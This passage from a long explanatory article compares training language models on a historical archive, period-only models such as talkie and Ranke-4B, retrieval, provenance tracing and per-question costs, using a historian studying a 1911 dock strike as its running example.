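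On a second set of questions, about company filings, Active Reading scored 26.8%, while the same base model with the filings in its prompt scored 44.4%. Lin and colleagues conclude that retrieval is still substantially ahead, because modern search systems reportedly find the right document almost every time on these tests. The trivia result is an impressive demonstration that an 8B model can absorb most of what a few thousand trivia questions ask about, but it is poor evidence against retrieval.

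Learning also became harder as the collection grew. Adding 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, still under 2% of the encyclopedia, substantially reduced accuracy on the trivia questions. The researchers recovered the lost accuracy by making the training steps 30 times larger and mixing in a lot of general text. They then applied the method to all six million articles, generating a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. The resulting model correctly answered 23.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, the larger test from which the trivia questions came, up from 7.3%. The 23.5% and the 66.3% can't be compared directly because the question sets differ, but the gap suggests that results on small collections don't reliably predict results on large ones.

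### SPA and the ratio of rewritten to original text

SPA, short for Scaling Prompt-engineered Augmentation, is much simpler. Tang and colleagues posted it in March 2026 and revised it in August. It uses seven fixed prompts for every document, and each supplies a seventh of the training text. The prompts ask for:

- the key concepts, explained one by one
- a mind map
- a list of implications
- questions and answers that call for critical thinking
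- a case study
- a discussion between two readers
- a teacher's explanation.

The main test used 200 passages, about 30,000 tokens in total, from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with crowdsourced questions. Qwen2.5 7B rewrote the passages, was trained on the rewritings, and then answered 974 questions without seeing the passages. Before training, it scored 31.3%. Training on five rewritings per passage, the number used in earlier work, raised the score to 58.2%, and 27 per passage raised it to 70.74%. SPA reached 87.7% with 22 million tokens of rewritings, roughly 700 times the original, and 91.27% with 3,200 rewritings per passage, which came to 120 million tokens, or about 4,000 times the original. The untrained model scored 91.38% when given the passages.

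So training can put nearly everything a reader would get from a text into the weights, if the text is short and the rewritten corpus is far larger than the original. But a text of 200 paragraphs would fit into a single prompt. The historian's 27 million tokens would become more than nine billion at EntiGraph's ratio and 108 billion at SPA's. She would have to pay to generate those tokens as well as to train on them.

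Tang and colleagues also used the QuALITY texts, with 455 million tokens of rewritings, and MultiHop-RAG, a set of 609 articles with questions that require combining several of them, with 15 million. These are the final scores, in per cent:

| Training text | SQuAD (Qwen2.5 7B) | QuALITY (Llama 3 8B) | MultiHop-RAG (Qwen2.5 7B) | MultiHop-RAG (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.31 | 39.27 | 60.91 | 73.16 |
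| Paraphrases | 86.86 | – | – | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.63 | 52.33 | – | – |
| SEAL | 74.23 | – | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.22 | 85.42 | 84.31 |
| Active Reading | 90.25 | 51.75 | 83.33 | 84.44 |
| SPA | 91.27 | 57.03 | 86.64 | 88.36 |

SPA scored highest in every comparison, but often by very little. On SQuAD it beat Active Reading by only ten questions. Plain paraphrases, which had done badly in both earlier studies, reached 86.9% on SQuAD with the same number of tokens, so on short passages the amount of rewriting seems to matter more than the method. The MultiHop-RAG scores look high partly because Llama 3 8B could already answer 73% of the questions without the articles.

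No single prompt explains SPA's results. At 22 million tokens, each of the seven prompts scored between 79.0% and 85.5% on SQuAD when used alone, and all seven together scored 87.7%. Dropping five of them raised the SQuAD score slightly, to 88.2%, but the remaining two did slightly worse than the full set on QuALITY.

SEAL is the most ambitious recipe, though it is the weakest in the SQuAD column. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a model to write its own training text. The model wrote several lists of implications of a passage. They trained a separate copy of the model on each list, tested each copy with questions about the passage, and then trained the original to write more like the list that helped most. This raised accuracy on SQuAD questions from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's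 own rewritings worked better than those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

The advantage disappeared as the amount of text grew. Tang and colleagues found that SEAL's rewritings had become very repetitive. A standard compression program shrank them 19-fold, compared with about fivefold for paraphrases and 4.4-fold for SPA. Rewarding rewritings for how well each worked on its own seems to have removed the variety that makes thousands of them useful together. SEAL also needs questions with known answers to calculate the reward, and the historian would have to write those.

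### What rewriting does to the evidence

With EntiGraph and SPA, the model trains on another model's rewritings of the minutes, with or without some general text, and never on the minutes themselves. Mistakes in the rewritings therefore become training data, and the training program can't distinguish them from the facts.

Tang and colleagues publish an example of each of their seven kinds of rewriting, all based on one paragraph about Sunnyside, a neighbourhood in Fresno, California. According to the source, Sunnyside was largely developed "in the 1950s through the 1970s". Three of the seven rewritings change this to the 1950s and 1970s, which removes the 1960s. One turns two main roads through the neighbourhood into its boundaries. It also adds that Fresno is California's fifth-largest city and that the golf course is known for its scenic views, neither of which is in the paragraph. The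 prompts for base models such as Qwen2.5 7B include an instruction to avoid unmentioned facts. A historian with the source open would notice the missing decade, but the trained model doesn't show her the source.

Better models make fewer of these mistakes. Yang, Band and colleagues read a few of the QuALITY books, checked a sample of what GPT-4 Turbo had written about them and found no factual errors. They warn that harder material could lead to more errors. Badly scanned minutes are hard because the rewriting model has to guess at a garbled surname. Its guess then appears in hundreds of clean rewritings, with no sign that the original was illegible.

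Rewriting also changes how much weight a topic gets, even when every sentence is true. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) looked at questions and answers that a model had written about an article on the dangers of AI. One passage discussed a short-term risk and a long-term risk, but the model wrote three questions about the short-term risk and only one about the long-term risk. Models trained on such pairs tended to answer questions about long-term risks with the short-term one, sometimes even when the retrieved passages gave the right answer. PA-RAG, which trains on such pairs, scored 38.8% with retrieval on ten QuALITY texts, while the untrained model scored 50.4%. In the historian's case, if a model wrote many questions about wages and few about dismissed men, it might explain every strike by wages after training on them.

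*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper technique that doesn't use machine paraphrases. It replaces random tokens in the input while keeping the original next tokens as the targets, so one sentence yields many different training inputs. This reduces the need for paraphrases and removes one source of invented facts, but the answers are no easier to trace to a source.

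### Side effects, and attempts to avoid them

Training Llama 3 8B on the 455 million tokens of QuALITY rewritings lowered its average on four general tests from 58.6% to between 53.3% and 54.3%, depending on the recipe. Tang and colleagues had not mixed in general text, the usual remedy. They found no loss in their SQuAD experiment, but the model they checked was trained on 11 million tokens, less than a tenth of the amount used to reach 91.27%. Mixing in general text doesn't always prevent the loss. Lin and colleagues used general text for half of their Wikipedia model's training data, and its score on a programming test still fell from 48.0% to 39.4%.

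Small adapters may reduce the risk of forgetting. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, trained a separate LoRA adapter for each document and found no serious forgetting on tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following. But software has to choose the right adapter for each question. Averaging the adapters of retrieved documents reduced accuracy on QuALITY from 70.8% with one document to 44.2% with ten.

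Instruction-following is especially easy to damage. Developers usually make a base model first and then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Continued pretraining on documents can undo some of that second stage, and outsiders seldom have the data to repeat it. DKL, short for Decoupled Knowledge Learning, gets around this by training an adapter on the base model and then adding it to the finished one:

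$$\theta^*=\theta_I+\alpha\,\Delta\theta_B$$

$\theta_I$ denotes the weights of the instruction-following model, $\Delta\theta_B$ is the change in the base model's weights from training on the documents, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of that change to add. During training, DKL also uses the instruction model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, because the two models represent some tokens differently.

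Bhushan and colleagues trained on the original text plus a small number of machine-written questions and answers. The average score on five general tests was 19.85 before training and 19.84 after, while two older methods lowered it by about a point. These tests mostly measure reasoning and knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about instruction-following. DKL also works only if the developer has released the base model, and finding a good value of $\alpha$ takes experimentation.

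Much of what the model learned came from the questions. When Bhushan and colleagues wrote questions for only the first three chapters of an IBM manual, closed-book accuracy rose by 26.4 points on those chapters and by 2.7 points on the other two chapters, compared with training on the text alone.

DKL also makes it possible to compare training, retrieval and the two together. The next table shows its results with those of the other methods. Scores are percentages and can be compared only within a row, because the models and question types differ between rows. "Search" means that software had to find the passages, and "supplied" means that the researchers put the right text in the prompt.

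| Method and test | Trained, closed-book | Untrained, with text | Trained, with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, QuALITY | 56.2 | 60.4 (search) | 62.6 |
| Active Reading, trivia | 66.3 | 65.9 (supplied) | – |
| Active Reading, company filings | 26.8 | 44.4 (supplied) | – |
| SPA, SQuAD | 91.3 | 91.4 (supplied) | – |
| LoRA, one adapter per text, QuALITY | 73.7 | 82.5 (supplied) | – |
| DKL, first IBM manual | 73.8 | 71.8 (search) | 86.6 |
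| DKL, second IBM manual | 41.0 | 61.2 (search) | 66.9 |
| DKL, ten QuALITY texts | 25.8 | 50.4 (search) | 54.6 |

Closed-book answering scores higher twice, by margins that could be due to chance. Combining training with retrieval did best in every row where researchers tested it. *AFCS* (2026), which generates its training text from individual facts, also treats retrieval as a complement to training, because retrieval gives the model outside evidence when it answers.

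The strongest argument for combining training with retrieval is that the weights can help when the search fails. On the first IBM manual, DKL raised accuracy in those cases from 54.2% to 79.3%. But that manual has only about 15,000 words, so it would fit in a prompt and need no search. On the QuALITY texts, accuracy when the search failed rose only from 14.7% to 21.8%.

If the search misses the page about the wage cut but the model correctly supplies the cause of the strike from its weights, the software will still cite the passages it did retrieve. The historian then gets a correct answer with the wrong references, and she has good reason to reject it when she checks them.

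## Language models trained only on historical texts: Ranke-4B and talkie

All the experiments so far started with a model already trained on modern text, so its answers can reflect hindsight. If the historian asks how worried the harbour board should have been about the union in August 1911, the answer can draw on the General Strike of 1926 and everything written about it since. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove knowledge of later events. They compare the model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed.

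Ranke-4B and talkie were trained from scratch, using only texts from before a chosen date. This is the strongest case for training on an archive, because retrieval has no equivalent. A retrieval system can restrict its search to documents from 1911, but the model that summarises them has still been trained on later texts.

### What the two projects have built and released

Ranke-4B, named after the nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke, is a project by researchers at the universities of Zurich and Cologne. According to a daily.dev summary of its project page, it is a family of models with four billion weights each, trained on 80 billion tokens. Each model has a different cutoff date: 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. A researcher could ask the 1929 and 1933 models the same question and see how the Depression years changed the answer.

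According to the summary, the team will publish its data, code and intermediate versions, with access rules because some content is sensitive. But SourcePulse's *history-llms* still listed the models as upcoming in May 2026, and two comparisons of period models, from June and September, leave them out. Outsiders apparently still can't test them, so nearly all the evidence below comes from other models.

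Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) announced talkie in *Introducing talkie*. The model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, the current cutoff for the US public domain, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Hugging Face's *talkie* page offers three models for download: the base model, a conversational version, and a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on web text. The page had no datasets in May 2026. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, quotes Levine's promise to share the training data or at least scripts to reproduce it. The team hoped to release a larger model in the summer, but in September they still described it as a plan on their page, and there has been no sign of a release since.

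### Keeping later knowledge out

Almost all text from before 1931 has to be transcribed from paper, so OCR errors are a serious problem. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on ordinary OCR text gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer OCR systems built on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages, so the team is developing its own OCR system.

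Modern facts also enter the training data through misdated documents. Göttlich explained on Hacker News (2025) that the Ranke team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date where several are possible. The talkie team filtered its data with a program that searches for anachronistic phrases. Even so, talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list three of his laws, though with the wrong years for two of them. It also reproduces some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations.

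Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced one such leak to a misdated volume. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and a 1913 cutoff, but it contained some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library data dated some journals and series by their first issue, so later volumes passed the filter.

Conversational training can also introduce modern material, because the usual example questions and answers are modern. The talkie team made examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers during further training, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour less authentic. An earlier version answered in listicles after the rating stage. Luo and colleagues were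 stricter with TypewriterLM. Every word in a training answer, apart from a short list of common function words, had to come from the historical passage it was based on.

### How well the models know their period

Luo and colleagues asked several period models about historical events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could describe and date correctly. For events before its cutoff, talkie gave the right year and some correct further information 34.5% of the time. TypewriterLM managed 6.2% and GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, 5.6%. Mr. Chatterbox, trained on Victorian texts, got one question right, and TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, got none. (Hobbyists can now build models of this sort, too. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, puts the cost of one with 340 million weights at about $80.)

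So the best of these models fails on most events that are famous enough for a small modern model to know. But the test found very little knowledge of later events. Even under a looser standard that ignored the year, talkie could describe only 0.9% of the events after 1930.

Period models do better at sounding like their period. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. In one version of the test, a model is right if it gives the words of the original text a higher probability than any of at least three alternatives, which are either factually wrong or anachronistic in style. These are some of the results, in per cent:

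| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing to a brief | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Talkie was clearly better than its twin, which is the fairest comparison because the two models differ only in their training text. The unadapted Qwen models did worse than random guessing at filling gaps, probably because they assign higher probability to modern-sounding alternatives. But most people would use a period model by asking it questions, and when models wrote their own answers, the period models could not compete with commercial ones. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is fully persuasive yet.

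### A letter and a way of speaking

Suppose the historian asks talkie what the harbour master wrote to the board on 14 August 1911. Her pages have never been online, so the letter is almost certainly not in the training data. Even if it were, a letter of 300 tokens would be about one part in 870 million of that data, and a fact has to appear in many forms in the training data before a model can recall it. Talkie did learn how such letters usually go, so it could easily fabricate an entire letter that begins "I beg to report that the men have refused to resume work", with a convincing grievance and a respectful close.

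Willison's test shows how readily talkie does this. He asked it for an SVG, a drawing written in code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that one "was generated in 1860", then described the bird's posture and said where the idea came from.

Now suppose she asks how people of the time spoke of striking dockers. No single document contains the answer, but thousands of newspaper reports and speeches have affected the probabilities the model assigns to words. She could ask the question a hundred times and count how often the answers blame outside agitators, or compare the probabilities of "agitators" and "hunger" after "The strike was the work of". If agitators come up constantly, she can treat that as a hypothesis and test it by searching her own newspapers for the word.

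Retrieval can also help with this question by finding, say, twenty editorials about the strike, with names and dates, which would be better evidence than a hundred generated answers. But the editorials might not be typical, and a modern model can misread period words in them. A period model starts from the usage of the time and can respond to questions that nobody asked people in 1911. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about a second world war, replied that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it mentioned possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia. Given the leaks, even this answer may reflect some hindsight.

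Talkie's answers may also not be "of the time" being studied. The historian Benjamin Breen tested talkie before its release and describes the results in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026). When he asked 100 separate copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. One reply gave Buchanan as the American president and Lincoln as his likely successor. When asked about themselves, the copies overwhelmingly described men, often in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. An answer about dockers may therefore reflect what educated Victorians wrote about them, fifty years before the strike. Wording the prompt in the style of a particular period moves talkie towards that period, but only roughly.

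### Training from scratch or fine-tuning a modern model

Training a model like talkie takes far more text than one archive holds. The obvious shortcut is to fine-tune a modern model on the period texts. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for studying how language changes. They divided Project Gutenberg books into five periods between 1750 and 1940, with 10 million tokens of training text for each. For every period, they trained small models with 345 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a variant of LoRA.

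To measure hindsight, they took example sentences from the Oxford English Dictionary in which a word has a sense that first appeared in a known year. The model had to supply the word. One sentence is about the police towing a car to a "pound", a sense first recorded in 1970. Among models for 1750 to 1820, the fine-tuned one ranked "pound" first, while those trained from scratch did not have it among their 100 likeliest words. Larger models supply more words of every kind, so Fittschen and colleagues also calculated

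$$\text{normalised leakage}=\frac{\text{share of later senses completed}}{\text{share of earlier senses completed}}$$

where "later" means after the end of the model's period. The fine-tuned models still leaked more. They were more fluent, scoring about ten points higher on a grammar test, but for this purpose that doesn't make up for the leakage. Training from scratch was also quicker, at about four and a half hours on one graphics processor against eight.

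The small models are less convincing as a guide to particular words. Fittschen and colleagues asked them to complete an 1837 sentence in which "cholera" is a disease of pigs. The word ranked 12th for the earliest period and fell outside the top 100 for the last, which they connect with the narrowing of "cholera" to one human disease. But it was also outside the top 100 for 1820 to 1850, when the sentence was written, and rose to about 49th in the next period. The fine-tuned models ranked it between 11th and 19th throughout, so they showed no such change. The models trained from scratch can suggest that a word is worth investigating, but a historian would need to read the texts to find out what happened to it.

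In the *Chronologic* results, fine-tuning raised Qwen's gap-filling score from 8.6% to 36.2%, nearly as high as talkie's, which suggests that fine-tuning is good enough for some purposes. It can apparently teach a model to write like the period without removing what the model learned about later periods. The historian's 27 million tokens would be enough to train a small model like those of Fittschen and colleagues. She could use it to compare word use, but it could not answer her questions.

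### Historians' arguments for and against

Göttlich and colleagues connect these models with two existing approaches to history. R. G. Collingwood wanted historians to rethink the thoughts of people in the past, and Robert Fogel used counterfactuals to study causes. A model without hindsight might help with both, because it could respond to a situation as people saw it before they knew the outcome.

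Breen is also enthusiastic, but rules out two uses. He says that talking to a model can't replace reading primary sources, and that a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln has no access to Lincoln's private thoughts. Of the uses that could work, he gives the lowest rank to exploring a period's "mental furniture", the assumptions, authorities and associations that its writers took for granted. He ranks testing counterfactuals higher, such as how likely a world war seemed to a model with a 1911 cutoff. He ranks conversational training on different genres higher still, for instance on Old Bailey court records instead of etiquette manuals, to see how the answers change.

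Breen's favourite use is simulation. Researchers could use probate inventories, parish records and court testimony to simulate a thousand ordinary French people, then have them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. Breen admits that this wouldn't show what really happened in 1789. It would also be very hard to check, because there is no record of such a debate to compare it with. A historian who needs evidence should probably rank simulation below studying how newspapers used a word, because she can check claims about word use.

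The main objection, which Göttlich and colleagues report from Ahmad, a participant in their workshop, is that the models reproduce inequalities in which archives survived, which ones libraries digitised and which languages dominate. More data of the same kind would not correct this. Underwood and colleagues add that compressing many documents into one model may blur the differences between them. In one of their examples, a British colonial commission in 1882 gave Macaulay the decisive role in introducing Western education to India. The Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's minute on the subject. A model asked what people thought might give the commission's view or a vague mixture of the two. Retrieval would at least present the two views separately, each with a name and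 date.

### Can the output be traced to documents?

A trained model doesn't record which documents influenced an answer, but researchers can look for them afterwards in two main ways. Both require the training data, so outsiders can't yet use either on talkie.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose full training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, is public. The tool uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a search that halves the list at each step can find them in about 42 steps.

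The tool finds the longest match starting at each position in the answer that stays within a sentence, and discards any that are part of a longer one. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, at most one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or contain rare words. The tool fetches up to ten documents for each remaining match and ranks them with BM25, using the question and answer as the query. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

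A model trained on the historian's pages might write, "Quay labourers walked out over reduced wages, which the harbour board had imposed in July." The tool would match the first seven words to the right newspaper report. It might also match "the harbour board had imposed" to a minute about dredging fees, and it would not check whether July is correct. It could even match a true phrase to a document that denies it, since "the board cut wages" also occurs in "It is false that the board cut wages". Liu and colleagues warn that the matched documents are not citations or supporting evidence and may not have caused the output. The top document's relevance averaged 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

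Rewording also makes it harder for OLMoTrace to identify a text's source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on program code after changing the names in it. Each changed name broke a match into shorter pieces that many documents shared, so for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. The same could happen with an answer that paraphrases the minutes.

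Influence functions address the question of cause. They estimate how much worse a model would have predicted an answer $a$ if the developers had left one document $z$ out of the training data:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_a\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_a^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_z$$

$\Delta\mathcal{L}_a$ is the estimated rise in the loss on the answer, $n$ is the number of training documents, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. $H$ corrects for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight. If the gradients for the answer and the document point in similar directions, training on the document also made the answer more probable. For example, suppose a model has two weights and the answer's gradient is (3, 4). Leaving out $H$, a document with gradient (4, 3) scores 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 before division by $n$, while one with gradient (4, −3) scores 0.

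For a model of talkie's size, $H$ would have 13 billion rows and as many columns, so any practical method has to approximate it. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens. Even an exact calculation would measure how much a document changed the probability of an answer, which is different from whether the document supports that answer. A report of a wage cut in another port could make the historian's answer more probable while proving nothing about her strike. And if five newspapers had printed the same report, each might get a low score, because without it the model would still have learned the report from the other four.

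Tracing a fact to its source is easier when the fact should not be in the data. Luo and colleagues could find the source of the Civil Rights Act in the training data because hardly any other document in a pre-1913 collection would mention it. By contrast, thousands of documents from 1911 mention reduced wages, and only a few could be about this strike.

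## What each approach costs for one collection

Suppose the county record office joins the historian's project and adds the papers of several neighbouring ports, bringing the collection to 150,000 pages. At 500 words a page, that is 75 million words, or 100 million tokens. The prices below are in US dollars and come from lists providers published between September and November 2026. The sums assume the model writes 1,000 tokens per question, including any reasoning, which providers bill as output.

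### Plain retrieval and multi-step search

For plain retrieval, the software cuts the text into 200,000 passages of 500 tokens and runs an encoder over each one once. Google Cloud charges $0.025 per million tokens for the encoder multilingual-e5-large, so encoding the archive's 100 million tokens costs $2.50. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a larger encoder at $0.13 per million tokens, or $13 for the archive. Each multilingual-e5-large vector has 1,024 numbers of four bytes each, so the 200,000 vectors take up about 0.8 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

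Each question then puts ten passages, or 5,000 tokens, into the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million prompt tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The prompt costs 5,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.01 and a 1,000-token answer costs 1,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.01, for a total of two cents per question. The same question costs a tenth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI lists at $0.10 and $0.50, and eight cents with the model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, at $8 and $40.

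In multi-step search, the model plans several searches and judges the results itself, so it processes far more text. *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) reports 177.6 million prompt tokens and 39.7 million output tokens for 1,752 questions about a French archive. That is about 101,000 prompt tokens and 23,000 output tokens per question, which would cost $0.20 + $0.23 = $0.43 at Sol's prices. The researchers paid only about two cents per question because they used a much cheaper model. The record office's collection is much larger than their archive and might need more searches per question.

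### Long stretches of text in the prompt

To skip the search, the office would have to fit the whole archive within the model's context limit, the most text it can handle at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's limit as 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, so the archive is more than a hundred times too big for one prompt.

To have a model read the whole archive for one question, the software would have to split the text into 112 prompts of up to 900,000 tokens, then have the model combine the partial answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs the same per token as Sol, and according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, recent Claude models accept up to a million tokens with no surcharge for long prompts. The 100 million prompt tokens cost $200, and the partial answers and the final merge add about a dollar. If the office can wait, Anthropic's batch service halves the price. That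 might occasionally be worth paying for a question that concerns every page.

A more practical plan is to pick one part of the archive, such as the harbour board's minutes for the years around the strike. A prompt of 900,000 tokens holds about 1,350 pages and costs $1.80, or $1.81 with the answer. This is still about 90 times the price of plain retrieval, and somebody has to choose the right 1,350 pages. Long prompts have become cheaper since September, when OpenAI charged double for them on GPT-6 Astra. Its November price list has only one rate.

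Prompt caching makes repeated questions about the same pages much cheaper. A model computes vectors for every token in a prompt and uses them again as it writes. The provider can store these vectors and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. For this to work, the documents have to come first and the question last.

On Sonnet 5.5, storing a prompt for an hour costs twice the normal input price, and each reuse costs a tenth of the normal price. Suppose the historian asks 20 questions about the 1,350 pages within the hour. Without caching, she pays 20 × $1.81 = $36.20. With caching, the first question costs $3.61 and each of the other 19 costs $0.19, so she pays $7.22.

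Caching the entire archive makes little sense. On Sol, storing 100 million tokens for 12 hours costs $500, and each question that uses them costs another $10. Google charges for storage by the hour instead. Storing the same tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost $50 an hour in 2026 and $100 an hour from January 2027, even if nobody asked a question.

Longer prompts can also make the answers worse. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues hid a relevant sentence in a long text and asked questions that shared almost no words with it, much as a question about "dockers" might depend on a page that mentions only "quay labourers". GPT-4o, one of the better models, fell from 99.3% accuracy with short texts to 69.7% with 32,000 tokens. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.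 The models in both studies are at least a year old, and current ones may well do better. The office can test a current model by asking about facts whose page it already knows and placing that page at different points in a long prompt.

### Caches computed in advance

The office could instead compute a cache once and keep it, but an ordinary cache of the archive would take up about 13 terabytes, compared with 0.8 gigabytes for the retrieval vectors. Llama 3 8B stores two vectors of 1,024 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 2 × 1,024 × 32 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

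In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a much smaller cache for each text. They have the model generate conversations about the text, then adjust the small cache until the model predicts nearly the same next tokens with it as with the full text in the prompt. The model's own weights don't change. On difficult tests with long documents, the model did as well with these caches as with the full text, while using 38.6 times less memory and processing 26.4 times as many tokens per second. It did worse with caches trained by next-token prediction on the text alone, which fits the poor results of continued pretraining on raw documents.

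A cartridge is therefore a compromise between prompting and training, and shares some of the drawbacks of training. Generating the conversations costs money, the model must have open internals, and the prompt contains no passages for an answer to cite. A cartridge gave good results on a text of 484,000 tokens, but the record office would need more than 200 cartridges, each covering a text of that size, and software to choose among them.

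### Training on the raw text and on rewritings

The usual estimate of the computation needed for training is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Predicting one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and computing how to change the weights takes about four more. For one pass of a model with eight billion weights over the archive, this gives

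$$C\approx 6\times(8\times10^{9})\times10^{8}=4.8\times10^{18}$$

A modern accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at its peak. If it sustains 40% of that, the pass takes 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

The office can pay a service to train the model instead of owning the chip. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists LoRA training of Qwen3-8B, an open model of this size, at $0.44 per million tokens, so one pass over the archive costs $44 and five passes cost $220. One pass costs $3,200 even for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The office can't train OpenAI's models because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users. Once Qwen3-8B is trained, a closed-book answer costs about $0.0006, since the prompt contains only the question and Thinking Machines charges $0.60 per million output tokens.

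A training pass over the raw text is cheap, and most of the money goes on the rewriting needed to make training work. Tang and colleagues used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to rewrite their QuALITY texts. At Thinking Machines' prices, generating a million tokens with that model costs $0.84, and training Qwen3-8B on them costs another $0.44. The next table gives the costs in dollars at the ratios of rewritten to original text used in earlier experiments. A ratio of 40 is roughly what Abonizio and colleagues used for news articles.

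| Ratio to the original | Rewritten tokens | Generating | Training, one pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 billion | 3,360 | 1,760 | 5,120 |
| 350 | 35 billion | 29,400 | 15,400 | 44,800 |
| 4,000 | 400 billion | 336,000 | 176,000 | 512,000 |

These totals exclude the cost of reading the source text into the rewriting model. At a ratio of 350, if each prompt were as long as its output, reading would add $11,550 at full price, or about $2,300 if nearly all of the text came from a cache. The ratio that an archive of this size would need is unknown, because the experiments with high ratios used tiny collections.

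### How many questions it takes to break even

The total cost of a route is a fixed sum plus a cost per question:

$$T(q)=F+cq$$

Here $F$ is what the office pays before anyone asks anything, $c$ is the cost per question and $q$ is the number of questions. Suppose route 2 has the higher fixed cost and the lower cost per question. The two totals are equal when $F_1+c_1q=F_2+c_2q$, so route 2 becomes cheaper after

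$$q^*=\frac{F_2-F_1}{c_1-c_2}$$

questions. These are the costs in dollars, using Sol or Sonnet 5.5 for the first four routes and Qwen3-8B for the trained ones:

| Route | Fixed | Per question | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 2.50 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Multi-step search | 2.50 | 0.43 | 4,300 |
| One prompt of 900,000 tokens, no caching | 0 | 1.81 | 18,100 |
| The whole archive in 112 prompts | 0 | 201 | 2,010,000 |
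| Training on the raw text, one pass | 44 | 0.0006 | 50 |
| Training on 350 times as much rewritten text | 44,800 | 0.0006 | 44,800 |

Training on rewritten text overtakes plain retrieval after

$$q^*=\frac{44{,}800-2.50}{0.02-0.0006}\approx 2.3\text{ million}$$

questions. At 100 questions a day, that would take 63 years. Part of the saving per question comes from Qwen3-8B being cheaper than Sol. If the office used Qwen3-8B for retrieval too, training would save only the 5,000 prompt tokens, worth about a tenth of a cent, and the break-even point would move to about 46 million questions.

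Training compares better with the more expensive methods, becoming cheaper than multi-step search on Sol after about 104,000 questions and cheaper than reading the whole archive after 223. But the office would be unlikely to use either of those methods for every question. Retrieval is cheaper than the single long prompt from the second question onwards.

The same formula is useful only if both methods answer about equally well, and training on the raw text did far worse than plain retrieval in the tests on recent news. By the formula, raw training becomes cheaper after only about 2,100 questions, but the office would save just two cents per answer, and the answers would often be wrong.

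### Costs that the price lists leave out

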